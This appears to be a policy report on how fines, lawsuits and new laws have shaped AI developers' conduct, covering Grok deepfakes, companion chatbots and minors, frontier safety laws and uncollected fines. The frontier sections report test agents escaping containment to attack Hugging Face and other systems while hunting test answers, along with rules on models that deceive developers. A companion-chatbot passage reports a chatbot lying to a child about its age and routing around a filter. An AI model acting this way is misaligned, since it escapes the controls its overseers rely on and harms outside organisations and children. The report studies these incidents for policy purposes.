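xAI, for its part, has tried to place responsibility on users. Musk wrote on 3 January that anyone using Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. In July the company sued a South Carolina man for allegedly generating child sexual abuse material, as Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, reported. It was xAI's first such lawsuit, and the company was facing other suits that blamed xAI instead. Suing users may deter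 some of them, but it doesn't require any change to the product.

### The €120 million fine that came first

On 5 December 2025, less than four weeks before the flood of images, the European Commission fined X €120 million in its first non-compliance decision under the Digital Services Act. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) lists three violations: X's paid blue checkmarks misled users about who was behind an account, its advertising database was inadequate, and it obstructed researchers' access to public data.

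The fine evidently did not make X cautious about Grok. The fine is an unusually direct test of specific deterrence because the images involved the same company and the same law, though a different duty. If X had become more careful in general, it would have assessed the risky new feature or withdrawn it at the first signs of abuse. X did neither, and did not restrict the feature until 9 January.

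However, this was a demanding test. xAI had probably built the feature before the fine arrived, and a few weeks is little time for a large company to change how it manages risk. X also could not learn anything specific about image generation from the violations. The employers in Johnson's study improved beyond the publicized violations, but they had up to three years.

X did respond to the decision with a plan to correct the violations, which the Commission approved in July 2026, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026). X is also challenging the fine in court, where the United States has decided to support it, as Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reported. A company can correct the violations a regulator has identified while contesting the penalty and taking new risks elsewhere.

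X also refused a request for data that Fontana and colleagues made in late 2025 under the Digital Services Act's rules on research access. They had to collect public conversations through their own accounts and began only in February, too late to measure the flood of images. If X had granted access, there might be one consistent set of figures from before and after the restrictions.

Clubic reports that Musk's company SpaceX, in its filing to go public, estimated the legal risks related to Grok at more than €460 million, nearly four times the fine. That estimate may affect xAI's decisions more than the fine did, though Grok's website was still hosting deepfakes when Clubic reported the figure.

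### Whether rival image generators changed

Rival developers had less to correct because their chatbots refused most such requests. The Reuters reporters tried the same or nearly the same requests on chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Meta, and all refused. In *Wired*'s tests, ChatGPT, Meta AI and Anthropic's Claude also refused, while Google's Gemini rejected one request and fulfilled another, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*.

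The reporters did not run the same tests before January, so these refusals are not evidence of general deterrence. The major developers had probably adopted such safeguards earlier, for their own commercial and legal reasons. After a security firm reported a weakness that allowed some intimate images, OpenAI fixed it. The scandal may have made OpenAI act faster, but the report alone was enough reason to fix the weakness.

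Deterrence would be easier to detect among services that specialize in sexual deepfakes. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Ribeiro, 2026) studied three such sites after the US House of Representatives passed a bill against publishing these images and the largest deepfake forum closed, both in 2025. It used data from other websites to estimate how much the three sites would have produced without those events. Actual production stayed at or above that estimate on every site.

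The two events came too close together to separate their effects. Users of the closed forum may have moved to the remaining sites, which could have hidden any deterrent effect the bill had on everyone else. Neither event was an enforcement action against an AI developer. Still, the result suggests that pressure on one well-known service will do little to reduce the supply from sites whose whole business is making such images.

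## Companion chatbots and protections for minors

A companion chatbot plays a character that people talk to for company, entertainment or romance. Since 2023, the makers of companion chatbots and of general chatbots such as ChatGPT have added many protections for teenagers. The causes are hard to separate because bereaved parents, regulators and legislators pressed the same few companies at about the same time. Unlike Grok's images on X, conversations with companion chatbots are private, so most of the evidence comes from the dates of events, company statements and small tests.

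### Replika's missing age checks

In February 2023, weeks before it suspended ChatGPT, the Garante ordered Luka, the American company that runs the companion chatbot Replika, to suspend the service in Italy, citing risks to children (Insurance Journal, 2025). Luka had declared that minors were not among Replika's users. But until 2 February 2023 it did not check users' ages at registration or later, according to a summary by the European Data Protection Board. 2B Advice's *Replika massively violates GDPR* (2025) adds that children could keep using the service even after saying they were under 18.

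The Garante fined Luka €5 million in a decision that Digital Policy Alert's *Italy* dates to 10 April 2025. Two years of pressure had led Luka to introduce age checks by then, but the Garante's technical assessments found them still deficient in several respects. This finding is firmer than most of the evidence on ChatGPT's changes in Italy, because the Garante examined the system directly.

The Replika case also offers a rough test of general deterrence. Character.AI, one of Replika's closest competitors, sold a very similar product and had good reason to follow the case. Yet a guide on the Welsh government's education site Hwb, apparently written in late 2025, says Character.AI only asked users for their date of birth, which they could easily falsify. Character.AI therefore had the same weakness as Replika more than two and a half years after the Italian order. It may have considered Italy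 too small a market to matter, much as OpenAI limited its age verification to Italy.

### What came just before each change

Private lawsuits preceded several of the main changes at Character.AI and OpenAI. Some were wrongful-death suits, in which a family seeks damages for a death it blames on the company.

| Date | Change | Pressure just before |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Character.AI acted to block sexual conversations with minors | The family of Sewell Setzer, who died by suicide at 14, sued the same day |
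| December 2024 | Character.AI improved its detection of banned content and promised parental controls | Two Texas families sued that month |
| 2 September 2025 | OpenAI promised stronger safeguards | The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, sued in late August |
| 29 September 2025 | OpenAI launched parental controls | The FTC demanded information from seven companies on 11 September |
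| 29 October 2025 | Character.AI announced an end to open-ended chat for under-18s | California enacted a chatbot law on 13 October, and two US senators announced a bill on 28 October |
| July and August 2026 | OpenAI widened its alerts to parents, then launched ChatGPT for Teens | Florida sued OpenAI in June |

The first row comes from eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. A company can't design new safeguards in a day, so Character.AI must have started work before the Setzer family filed its suit. It may have expected the suit or been responding to the death itself. The December measures included a reminder after an hour of chatting (TechRadar, *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore*), but they did not keep minors off the platform (ccstartup, 2025).

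According to TechRadar's *ChatGPT is getting parental controls starting today*, OpenAI's parental controls were part of a push for stronger safeguards that the company had described on 2 September. The FTC's demands of 11 September therefore did not start that work, though they may have sped it up. Other officials probably influenced the design. In *Introducing parental controls* (2025), OpenAI said the controls were meant to help families support teenagers' use of AI, and that it had worked closely with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Both were then reviewing OpenAI's planned corporate restructuring, which gave them leverage that few regulators have over a developer.

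The controls work only if a parent and a teenager agree to link their accounts. The teenager's account then gets less graphic content and less sexual, romantic or violent role-play, and the parent can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable. If OpenAI's software detects signs of possible self-harm, a small team reviews the conversation and alerts the parent if the distress seems acute. OpenAI also said it was building a system to predict users' ages so it could apply the teenage settings without waiting for a parent. On the five-level scale, this is mostly a user control, with some change to model outputs.

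### Character.AI gives up its teenage chats

Character.AI went much further in October 2025, when it decided to bar users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters from 25 November. The Australian online safety regulator, eSafety, also records the change. The company said it had seen news reports and "received questions from regulators" about what teenagers might encounter (SiliconANGLE, 2025). *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) reported that the company was also facing several lawsuits.

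Futurism noted that the announcement did not mention those suits. The omission is weak evidence that the suits didn't matter, because a company defending itself against negligence claims has good reason not to link a safety measure to them. The company's chief executive, Karandeep Anand, also said it would eventually have ended teenage chats anyway (Deccan Herald).

New law cannot fully explain the decision either. California's SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, that the chatbot is not human. Operators must also keep sexually explicit material from these users and have a procedure for responding to any user who expresses suicidal thoughts. The law doesn't require companies to stop their chatbots from talking to teenagers. The senators' bill would have banned companion chatbots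 for minors, but the senators announced it only one day before Character.AI announced its ban.

The regulators' questions are therefore a plausible cause, which the company itself named, although the FTC had not accused it of anything. The lawsuits probably mattered too. The change may have cost the company less than it seemed to. It affected about 10% of Character.AI's 20 million users. But the company was spending $10 million a month on computing in 2025, and its revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month, according to 404 Media figures relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). If most of the teenagers used the free version, losing them may even have saved money.

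Anand hoped that the ban would raise standards across the industry, but the largest competitors chose milder measures. Nolan reports that Meta planned to let parents block their children's chats with AI characters and see summaries of the topics discussed. Meta was already under pressure over internal guidelines that, according to Reuters, had allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. OpenAI continued to allow teenage users and launched a product for them the following August.

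### Families, the FTC and the states

Private suits and regulators' actions are not really separate causes of changes in developer behavior. When the FTC opened its inquiry, Commissioner Mark Meador cited Adam Raine's death and the advice ChatGPT had given him (The Washington Times, 2025). A family can sue without waiting for an agency, and its complaint can give the agency a documented case. But a family mainly seeks compensation for its own loss and may settle before a court orders any change to the product.

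State attorneys general have since made similar accusations. On 14 October 2026, eight of them sued OpenAI in separate state courts, alleging that ChatGPT reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and coaches users to harm themselves and others. Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) also reports dozens of private suits. The states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards (Scripps News, *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children*, 2026).

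OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" into ChatGPT. The suits came despite those protections, two months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens. This may weaken deterrence, since a company gains less from adding protections if the states will sue it anyway, though the protections could still reduce what it has to pay.

The sums at stake are much larger than in the European privacy cases. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that Meta had recently agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety on social media. If OpenAI saw even a 1% chance of a settlement that size, the expected cost would be $180 million, far more than the Garante's annulled €15 million fine.

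### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Large penalties deter a company less if it can't pay them. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 with more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Colin Adams, its chief executive at the time, blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds" (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*).

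Legal pressure contributed to the company's bankruptcy, but the company would have been losing money even without the lawsuits. By its own figures, it spent $56.1 million on computing in the first eight months of 2026, or about $7 million a month, which is more than it had ever earned in a month. The bankruptcy is therefore poor evidence that enforcement destroys AI companies, and competitors with more money have little reason to conclude that it does.

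The bankruptcy also exposed a limit of the 2025 ban, which stopped minors from starting new conversations but left Character.AI holding the old ones. The company planned to auction its platform and users' chat histories on 1 December 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026), the chats came from more than 21 million American accounts, including over 2.1 million registered to minors. Hong reported in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (2026) that the $10 million bid came from a company formed one day earlier, and that the deal placed no privacy limits on the buyer.

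Forty-two attorneys general asked the court to reject Character.AI's bankruptcy sale. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, argued that the court should first find out whether the company had any right to the data behind its models. The FTC's deletion orders rest on the same concern, but here the states had to raise it while creditors waited for money from the sale.

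### Whether the protections work

Tests of ChatGPT's protections have produced mixed results. In October 2026 the child safety group Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk after it failed in five areas (Bonifacic, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, 2026). The product blocked sexual role-play, but alerts rarely reached parents (송, *오픈AI 청소년용 챗GPT, 성적 역할극은 막았지만 부모 알림은 거의 울리지 않았다*, 2026). Common Sense Media campaigns for stricter laws, but it had advised OpenAI on the original parental controls and called them "a good starting point".

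OpenAI objected that the link between a parent's account and a teenager's takes several hours to become active. *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* (Brinsa, 2026) describes another test that month that largely avoided this problem. Researchers created four ChatGPT accounts for imaginary 13-year-olds in the United States, Britain, Ireland and Canada, linked each one to a parent's account, and waited at least a day before asking any questions. They judged 49 of the first 120 answers (41%) harmful.

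The British and Irish parent accounts received an alert within 15 minutes of the first questions about suicide and self-harm. The American and Canadian accounts had still received none at least five days after testing ended. Four accounts are too few to show how often alerts fail or whether the country made a difference, but a delay of a few hours can't explain the missing alerts.

The evidence on Character.AI is more alarming and harder to date. A character called Kai told a researcher posing as a 12-year-old that he was 21, according to a bankruptcy filing that Brinsa quotes. When Character.AI's filter blocked a message in a sexual exchange, Kai tried to move the conversation to a private chat. In tests by two consumer groups, a chatbot posing as a therapist promised that anything the user shared would stay "just between you and me". These conversations show that the company's filters could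 miss serious deception, but they don't show that the ban on teenage chats failed, because they may have taken place before it.

Both ChatGPT tests used accounts that gave a teenager's age, so they could not measure how many children gain access by claiming to be adults. To measure that, testers would have to pose as children on several services, give false birth dates and record how often each service noticed. The Garante's assessment of Replika was closer to such an audit, but it covered only one product.

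### From individual cases to general duties

New York's S9051B, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, turns many of the earlier complaints into rules for the whole market. It bans twelve categories of chatbot features for minors, including suggestions that the chatbot is human, claims of a personal or professional relationship with the user, and flattery (Fox Rothschild). Kai and the supposed therapist would both have broken these rules.

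The law covers any generative AI chatbot that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", not only companion apps, with exemptions for narrow uses such as customer service, according to Bot Mutiny. An earlier version applied only when the operator actually knew that a user was under 18 (BillTrack50), so a company could have avoided the rules by not asking users their age. The final law instead treats users of unknown age like minors. Companies must offer more than one way to prove age, including one that does not require a government ID, and must delete the age data afterward (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*).

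Levy (2026) reported in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that a court can also shut down a chatbot or order a company to destroy data. If a court counted each affected teenager as one violation, the penalties for 1,000 teenagers could reach $25 million, five times Replika's fine in nominal terms.

A California law from September 2026 requires chatbot developers to publish yearly assessments of the risks to children and submit to independent audits (Xinhua, *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots*, 2026). These duties concern testing, the fifth level of change, which earlier actions on companion chatbots had barely addressed.

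Publicized cases clearly helped produce these laws. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, justified hers by pointing to "too many tragic incidents that should have been stopped" (Gioino, *'As New York’s mom Governor, I’m taking action'*, 2026). Steve Padilla, the state senator behind California's first chatbot law, also cited mounting stories of what could go wrong. But most of these stories came from families and journalists, not enforcement actions. Regulators contributed in another way in New York, where the attorney general's office helped write the bill (Common Sense Media, *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors*, 2026).

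For companion chatbots, the case that enforcement changes developers' behavior through legislation is stronger than the case that it deters companies generally. Replika's punishment did not lead Character.AI to verify ages, and Character.AI's troubles did not lead its largest competitors to stop teenage chats. New York's law will bind them all, including companies that no regulator has contacted. The change in the law is certain, but its effect on products is still a prediction and will depend on how actively the attorney general enforces it.

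The law may also have effects its supporters did not want. The Business Council of New York State warned that the bill would "effectively ban minors" from increasingly essential tools (Bloomberg Government, *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*). A company that finds twelve prohibitions hard to build into a model could exclude teenagers in New York altogether, as Character.AI did everywhere. Comparing the same chatbot in New York and in a state without such a law, before and after 1 January, would show whether companies redesigned their products, withdrew them from teenagers or changed very little.

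## Frontier safety rules and government pressure on developers

Like New York's chatbot law, several new laws on frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models) set general duties instead of targeting particular companies. They cover the practices that matter most for severe risks, such as testing a model for dangerous capabilities and reporting serious incidents. Some also require a safety framework, a document explaining what a developer will test for and what it will do if a model turns out to be dangerous.

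| Law | Main duties | Who enforces it | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents | European Commission, through its AI Office | Duties since August 2025, enforcement powers since August 2026; information requests but no announced fine or order |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, make no misleading statements about compliance, report critical safety incidents | State attorney general | In force since January 2026; no announced fine or order |
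| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework, report incidents | State attorney general | Takes effect in January 2027 |

The Chinese business outlet Yicai reported that the AI Omnibus, an amending law, postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but that enforcement against providers of general-purpose models began on schedule. Illinois has also passed a frontier law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares it with those of California and New York.

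### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

In February 2026, a watchdog group called the Midas Project made the first public accusation under SB 53. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said was the first to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity risk in the company's safety framework. At that level, the framework calls for safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

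OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It interpreted the framework as requiring those safeguards only for models that also have long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and its tests indicated that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked it. But OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive way to measure such autonomy. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before releasing the model.

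The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. It does not appear to have announced a case over the model since.

SB 53 largely holds developers to promises they write themselves. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called this a very low floor and thought it made OpenAI's alleged violation more embarrassing. This approach also gives developers a reason to write vague promises. If California had fined OpenAI, other developers might have tested their models more carefully, but they could also have protected themselves by adding exceptions to their frameworks.

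### Which incidents developers have to report

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities when AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human direction, escaped from the test environment. About 700 of them attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days and accessed five customer datasets. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

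SB 53 did not cover the attack, as Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains the gap. Three of the law's four kinds of reportable incident apply only after physical harm has occurred. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if this "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", which a developer can rarely judge with confidence. The law also applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and OpenAI has not said publicly whether the model mainly responsible for the attack exceeded that threshold.

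A month after the attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). OpenAI gave up fairly little by changing its position, because its incident was already public and a stricter law would also bind its competitors. A state executive order has since called for a new definition of reportable incidents that covers loss of control.

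The AI Act's reporting duty is broader but unclear. Its definition of a "serious incident" includes serious harm to property, which lawyers generally take to mean physical objects. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches but do not bind companies or courts. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office anyway. It did not report a May incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a registry of software packages, with hundreds of uploads, some of which tried to steal passwords. It has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

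All three incidents happened before the Commission could fine a provider, so OpenAI's choices are weak evidence of how it will respond to the threat of fines. OpenAI could not have kept the July attack quiet, which sets it apart from the other cases. According to California's later lawsuit, OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face. If developers report mainly what outsiders have already discovered, the duty to report adds little to what regulators know. The Institute for Law & AI suggests clearer definitions and better treatment for companies that report everything.

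### The Commission's first moves

Five weeks after the Commission received its powers, its spokesman Thomas Regnier warned that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). For a developer with many European customers, a recall would probably cost more than the maximum fine of 3% of turnover. But the threat's credibility depends on the Commission's ability to judge a model, and the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

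The EU AI Office did at least formally demand more information from OpenAI and Anthropic after judging the documents they had disclosed about their agents' attacks insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarized in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's case involved a model that had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations.

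Whether the Office could punish either company is less certain, because the AI Act mainly covers models on the EU market. OpenAI says that the internal model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was "not intended for public release". But agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July while the incident was under way, also took part. The Institute for Law & AI thinks Sol's involvement makes it clearer that the reporting duty applies. The Act would be harder to apply to an attack that involved only unreleased models. That is a serious weakness in a law meant to address loss of control, because developers test their newest models before releasing them.

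### California's lawsuit over testing

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack. The caption of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped, and misled the public about its safeguards. It also accuses OpenAI of breaking its internal policies, an accusation similar to the Midas Project's.

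Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reported that California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000. A court could count violations differently, and the state also wants any profits from the alleged misconduct.

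The court order California is seeking could matter far more than the penalties because it would require OpenAI to change how it tests and monitors its models. This would be a change at the fifth level, which neither the European privacy orders nor the FTC's deletion orders required.

OpenAI had already begun making such changes. In a report on 26 August, it said that it was building more isolated test environments, restricting internet access and adding monitoring. Bonta's investigation cannot have prompted those measures, because he announced it in September. The AI Office sent its first information requests on 24 August, too late for OpenAI to have designed the measures in response. The attack is enough to explain them, particularly as the agents had also broken into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, but OpenAI would also have expected regulators to ask how it had responded.

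California's investigation has had a clearer effect on what the public knows. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the 80 or more incidents it acknowledged to the state. But California accuses OpenAI in its complaint of obstructing the investigation by answering subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that the company had engaged constructively and that the suit singled it out for a problem every major developer has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

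Developers often have to switch off a model's safeguards to find out what it can do, and the AI Act requires adversarial testing. If every escape during a test creates liability, a developer might run fewer dangerous tests instead of containing them better. An enforcement order that required isolation and monitoring but let developers choose their tests would reduce that risk.

### Changes before anyone was punished

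Some developers accepted new commitments before a regulator could penalize them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models in the summer of 2025, a year before the Commission could fine anyone. Meta refused to sign. The code is voluntary, but signing it has practical advantages because the Commission has said that signatories can count on "increased trust" and that it will focus on whether they follow the code. A separate EU code on labeling AI-generated content had more than 180 organizations on its first published list of signatories, according to Yicai, as the labeling duties took effect in August 2026.

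General deterrence cannot explain these signatures, because no company had yet been penalized under the AI Act. A new statute raises the chance of enforcement (p in the compliance inequality) from zero for every company it covers, on a date known in advance. Developers may therefore still be acting out of fear of a fine, even without having seen a competitor fined.

Timing helps separate the effects of laws from those of punishments. Changes caused by a law should cluster around the date its duties begin and appear even at companies in no trouble, while changes caused by a punishment should follow a particular case. The signatures on the code fit the first pattern, but they are weaker evidence that testing improved. OpenAI and Anthropic had both published safety frameworks in 2023, before the AI Act or SB 53 became law, so signing may have committed them to little that they weren't already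 doing. The laws did clearly change the consequences of breaking a published promise.

That consequence depends on someone noticing. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, describes supervision before August 2026 as very cooperative. The AI Office has since opened a channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build on other developers' models. Whistleblowers could be especially useful because employees can see when a developer has skipped a test, which outsiders usually can't.

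### ChatGPT's new duties under the Digital Services Act

The EU's designation of ChatGPT on 31 August 2026 was not a punishment either. The Digital Services Act's strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI had reported passing that number. The Commission brought ChatGPT under those rules by classing it as a search engine, according to an AFP report in *The Straits Times*. OpenAI has until the end of December to comply. It must assess and reduce the risks ChatGPT poses, including those to minors, users' health, elections and public security.

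These duties cover the service people use, so they add little protection against an accident with an unreleased model. They could still affect testing, since OpenAI will have to assess risks across the whole service, such as harm to users' mental health. ChatGPT is the first chatbot under these rules, so its rivals provide a rough comparison. If OpenAI introduces safeguards around the deadline and developers of similar chatbots below the threshold do not, the designation is a likely cause. If they all add safeguards at the same time, the cause could be competition or a law that covers every provider.

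### The Pentagon's action against Anthropic

Governments can also penalize a developer for keeping restrictions on its models. In early 2026 the US Department of Defense wanted Anthropic to permit "all lawful use" of its model Claude, but the company refused to allow domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. On 3 March the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. It ordered Claude removed from its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using it in defense work. The courts have split, according to the Institute for Law & AI. A federal judge in California found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, but two of three appeals judges in Washington upheld the exclusion and held that a company can be a supply-chain risk without bad intent. Anthropic, which had earlier relaxed some restrictions for the department,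 offered to help it switch suppliers and asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. OpenAI, meanwhile, soon announced its own agreement to supply the department. The designation did not make Anthropic give up these two limits, but it showed competitors that such limits can lose a company government business within days, much faster than any penalty for poor safety testing has come.

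## Whether penalties hold up and what they change inside companies

The Pentagon could stop using Claude without a court's permission, but a regulator that fines a company may have to defend the fine on appeal and then collect it. If fines are regularly overturned or never collected, publicized enforcement may mainly show that regulators are active. However, a company can change its conduct because of a fine it never pays, so payment records are easier to interpret alongside employees' accounts of decisions inside their companies.

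### Ofcom's unpaid fines

By 6 October 2026 Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers under the Online Safety Act, totalling over £7 million. Only two providers had paid, according to *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter from Ofcom to a House of Lords committee. Their payments came to £135,000, less than 2% of the total. Those two owed an average of £67,500 each, while the other nine owed an average of more than £760,000 each.

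The low figure partly reflects whom Ofcom chose to pursue. Its early cases focused on smaller services that posed particular risks to British users, the vast majority of which operate from abroad. If a company has assets in Britain, Ofcom can obtain a court judgment for the debt and send bailiffs to seize them. Otherwise, it often needs help from foreign police and private specialists to find people or property it can act against, and a foreign court may not recognize the British judgment. Some providers have deliberately incorporated in countries that require companies to disclose very little.

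Ofcom expects larger firms to be more likely to pay, and to have British assets it can pursue if they don't. This should apply to the leading AI developers, several of which have offices in London. But Ofcom's expectation is a forecast, and a large firm can afford a long appeal.

Ofcom also can't ask a court to block a site or cut off its income just because the provider hasn't paid a fine. The provider has to be breaking its safety duties at the time. A provider that adds age checks or blocks British visitors can therefore leave its fine unpaid with little immediate risk. Griffiths suggests that Parliament could close this gap and also let Ofcom order urgent interim measures without going to court.

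Payment rates understate the effect of enforcement on the companies fined, because a provider that has not paid may still have changed its conduct, which was the main purpose of the fine. In September 2026 Ofcom (2026) fined a pornography provider £700,000 for having no age checks and £30,000 for failing to answer an information request, and announced at the same time that the site had introduced checks. Payment rates matter more for deterring similar companies, which can see that most of those that waited for Ofcom to act have so far paid nothing.

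### Amazon's annulled fine

In July 2021 Luxembourg's data protection authority, the CNPD, fined Amazon €746 million over its use of personal data to target advertising. An appeal court annulled the fine more than four and a half years later, according to Reuters' *Win for Amazon as Luxembourg court scraps record $854 million privacy fine* (2026).

According to CNPD (2026), the court confirmed that Amazon could not rely on legitimate interest for this advertising and had not informed users properly. OpenAI also chose legitimate interest as its legal basis for training ChatGPT, though that is a different use of data.

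The fine failed because the CNPD had not established that Amazon's violations were negligent, or considered whether a milder measure, such as a reprimand, would have been enough, according to PPC Land's *Why Amazon no longer has to pay its €746m GDPR fine* (2026). Negligence mattered because the EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that an authority can fine a company only for intentional or negligent violations, and the CNPD had accepted that Amazon's were not intentional. That ruling came more than two years after the fine but still applied, because the court was interpreting what the GDPR had meant from the start. The CNPD now has to reconsider the penalty.

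By January 2026 Amazon had switched to asking users for consent, and the CNPD agreed that Amazon was complying with the law. The CNPD credits its own action for the switch. This was a deeper change than a new privacy notice, and Amazon had reason to resist it, since it had argued that relying on consent would limit the data it could use for targeting.

But the timing leaves the cause uncertain. A judge suspended the CNPD's corrective measures in December 2021, so for years Amazon did not have to obey them. Amazon had also adjusted some practices before the CNPD decided the case, and other platforms faced pressure over the same legal basis.

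A court can also uphold part of a fine. In December 2025, France's Council of State reduced a separate fine on Amazon France Logistique from €32 million to €15 million after considering necessity and negligence. A company that expected this result would count 47% of the original fine in the compliance inequality.

### Clearview AI's refusal to pay

Clearview AI, an American company, sells searches of face photos collected from the internet, mainly to police forces and governments. It says it has more than 60 billion photos. noyb, an Austrian privacy group that campaigns against Clearview, estimates the company's fines from the French, Greek, Italian and Dutch authorities at roughly €100 million. Several authorities also issued bans. noyb says Clearview neither challenged nor obeyed these decisions. The Star's *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations*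 (2025) reports noyb's explanation that Clearview can ignore them because it has no establishment in the EU.

In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers. Executives could go to prison if convicted, and those who travel to Europe would be at particular risk. They would find the risk of prison harder to ignore than a fine on a company with no European office, but prosecutors first have to take up the complaint.

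Clearview appealed in Britain after the ICO, the privacy regulator, fined it £7.5 million in May 2022 and issued an enforcement notice. A tribunal ruled in 2023 that the ICO had no jurisdiction. A higher tribunal largely reversed that decision in October 2025, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025).

The Court of Appeal scheduled a three-day hearing from 19 October 2026 on whether the ICO had the power to fine Clearview, more than four years after it did so. The court does not appear to have ruled yet. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) describes three disputed points: whether Clearview itself monitors the behavior of people in Britain, whether its work relates to monitoring by its customers, and whether British privacy law exempts that work because the customers are foreign states. If Clearview loses,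 the case is due to return to the first tribunal, which would then consider the fine itself.

Burt (2026), in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*, reports that Clearview argues an order to delete data could end its business. That risk would help explain why the company has spent years fighting a £7.5 million case, but not why it ignored bans elsewhere in Europe. Private claims against Clearview in the United States also remain unsettled because an appeals court threw out a class settlement, according to Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift*.

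### What competitors can infer from a failed fine

| Fine | Latest known result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon France Logistique, €32m | Reduced to €15m | Merits: the court considered necessity and negligence |
| Amazon in Luxembourg, €746m | Annulled, but the CNPD may impose another | Procedure: the CNPD skipped required steps |
| OpenAI in Italy, €15m | Annulled | Procedure: the case belonged to another authority |
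| Clearview in four EU countries, about €100m | Not collected | The company has no EU establishment and ignores the decisions |
| Clearview in Britain, £7.5m | Under appeal | The company disputes the ICO's jurisdiction |
| Nine providers fined by Ofcom, over £6.8m | Not collected by October 2026 | Most targets of Ofcom's early cases operate from abroad |

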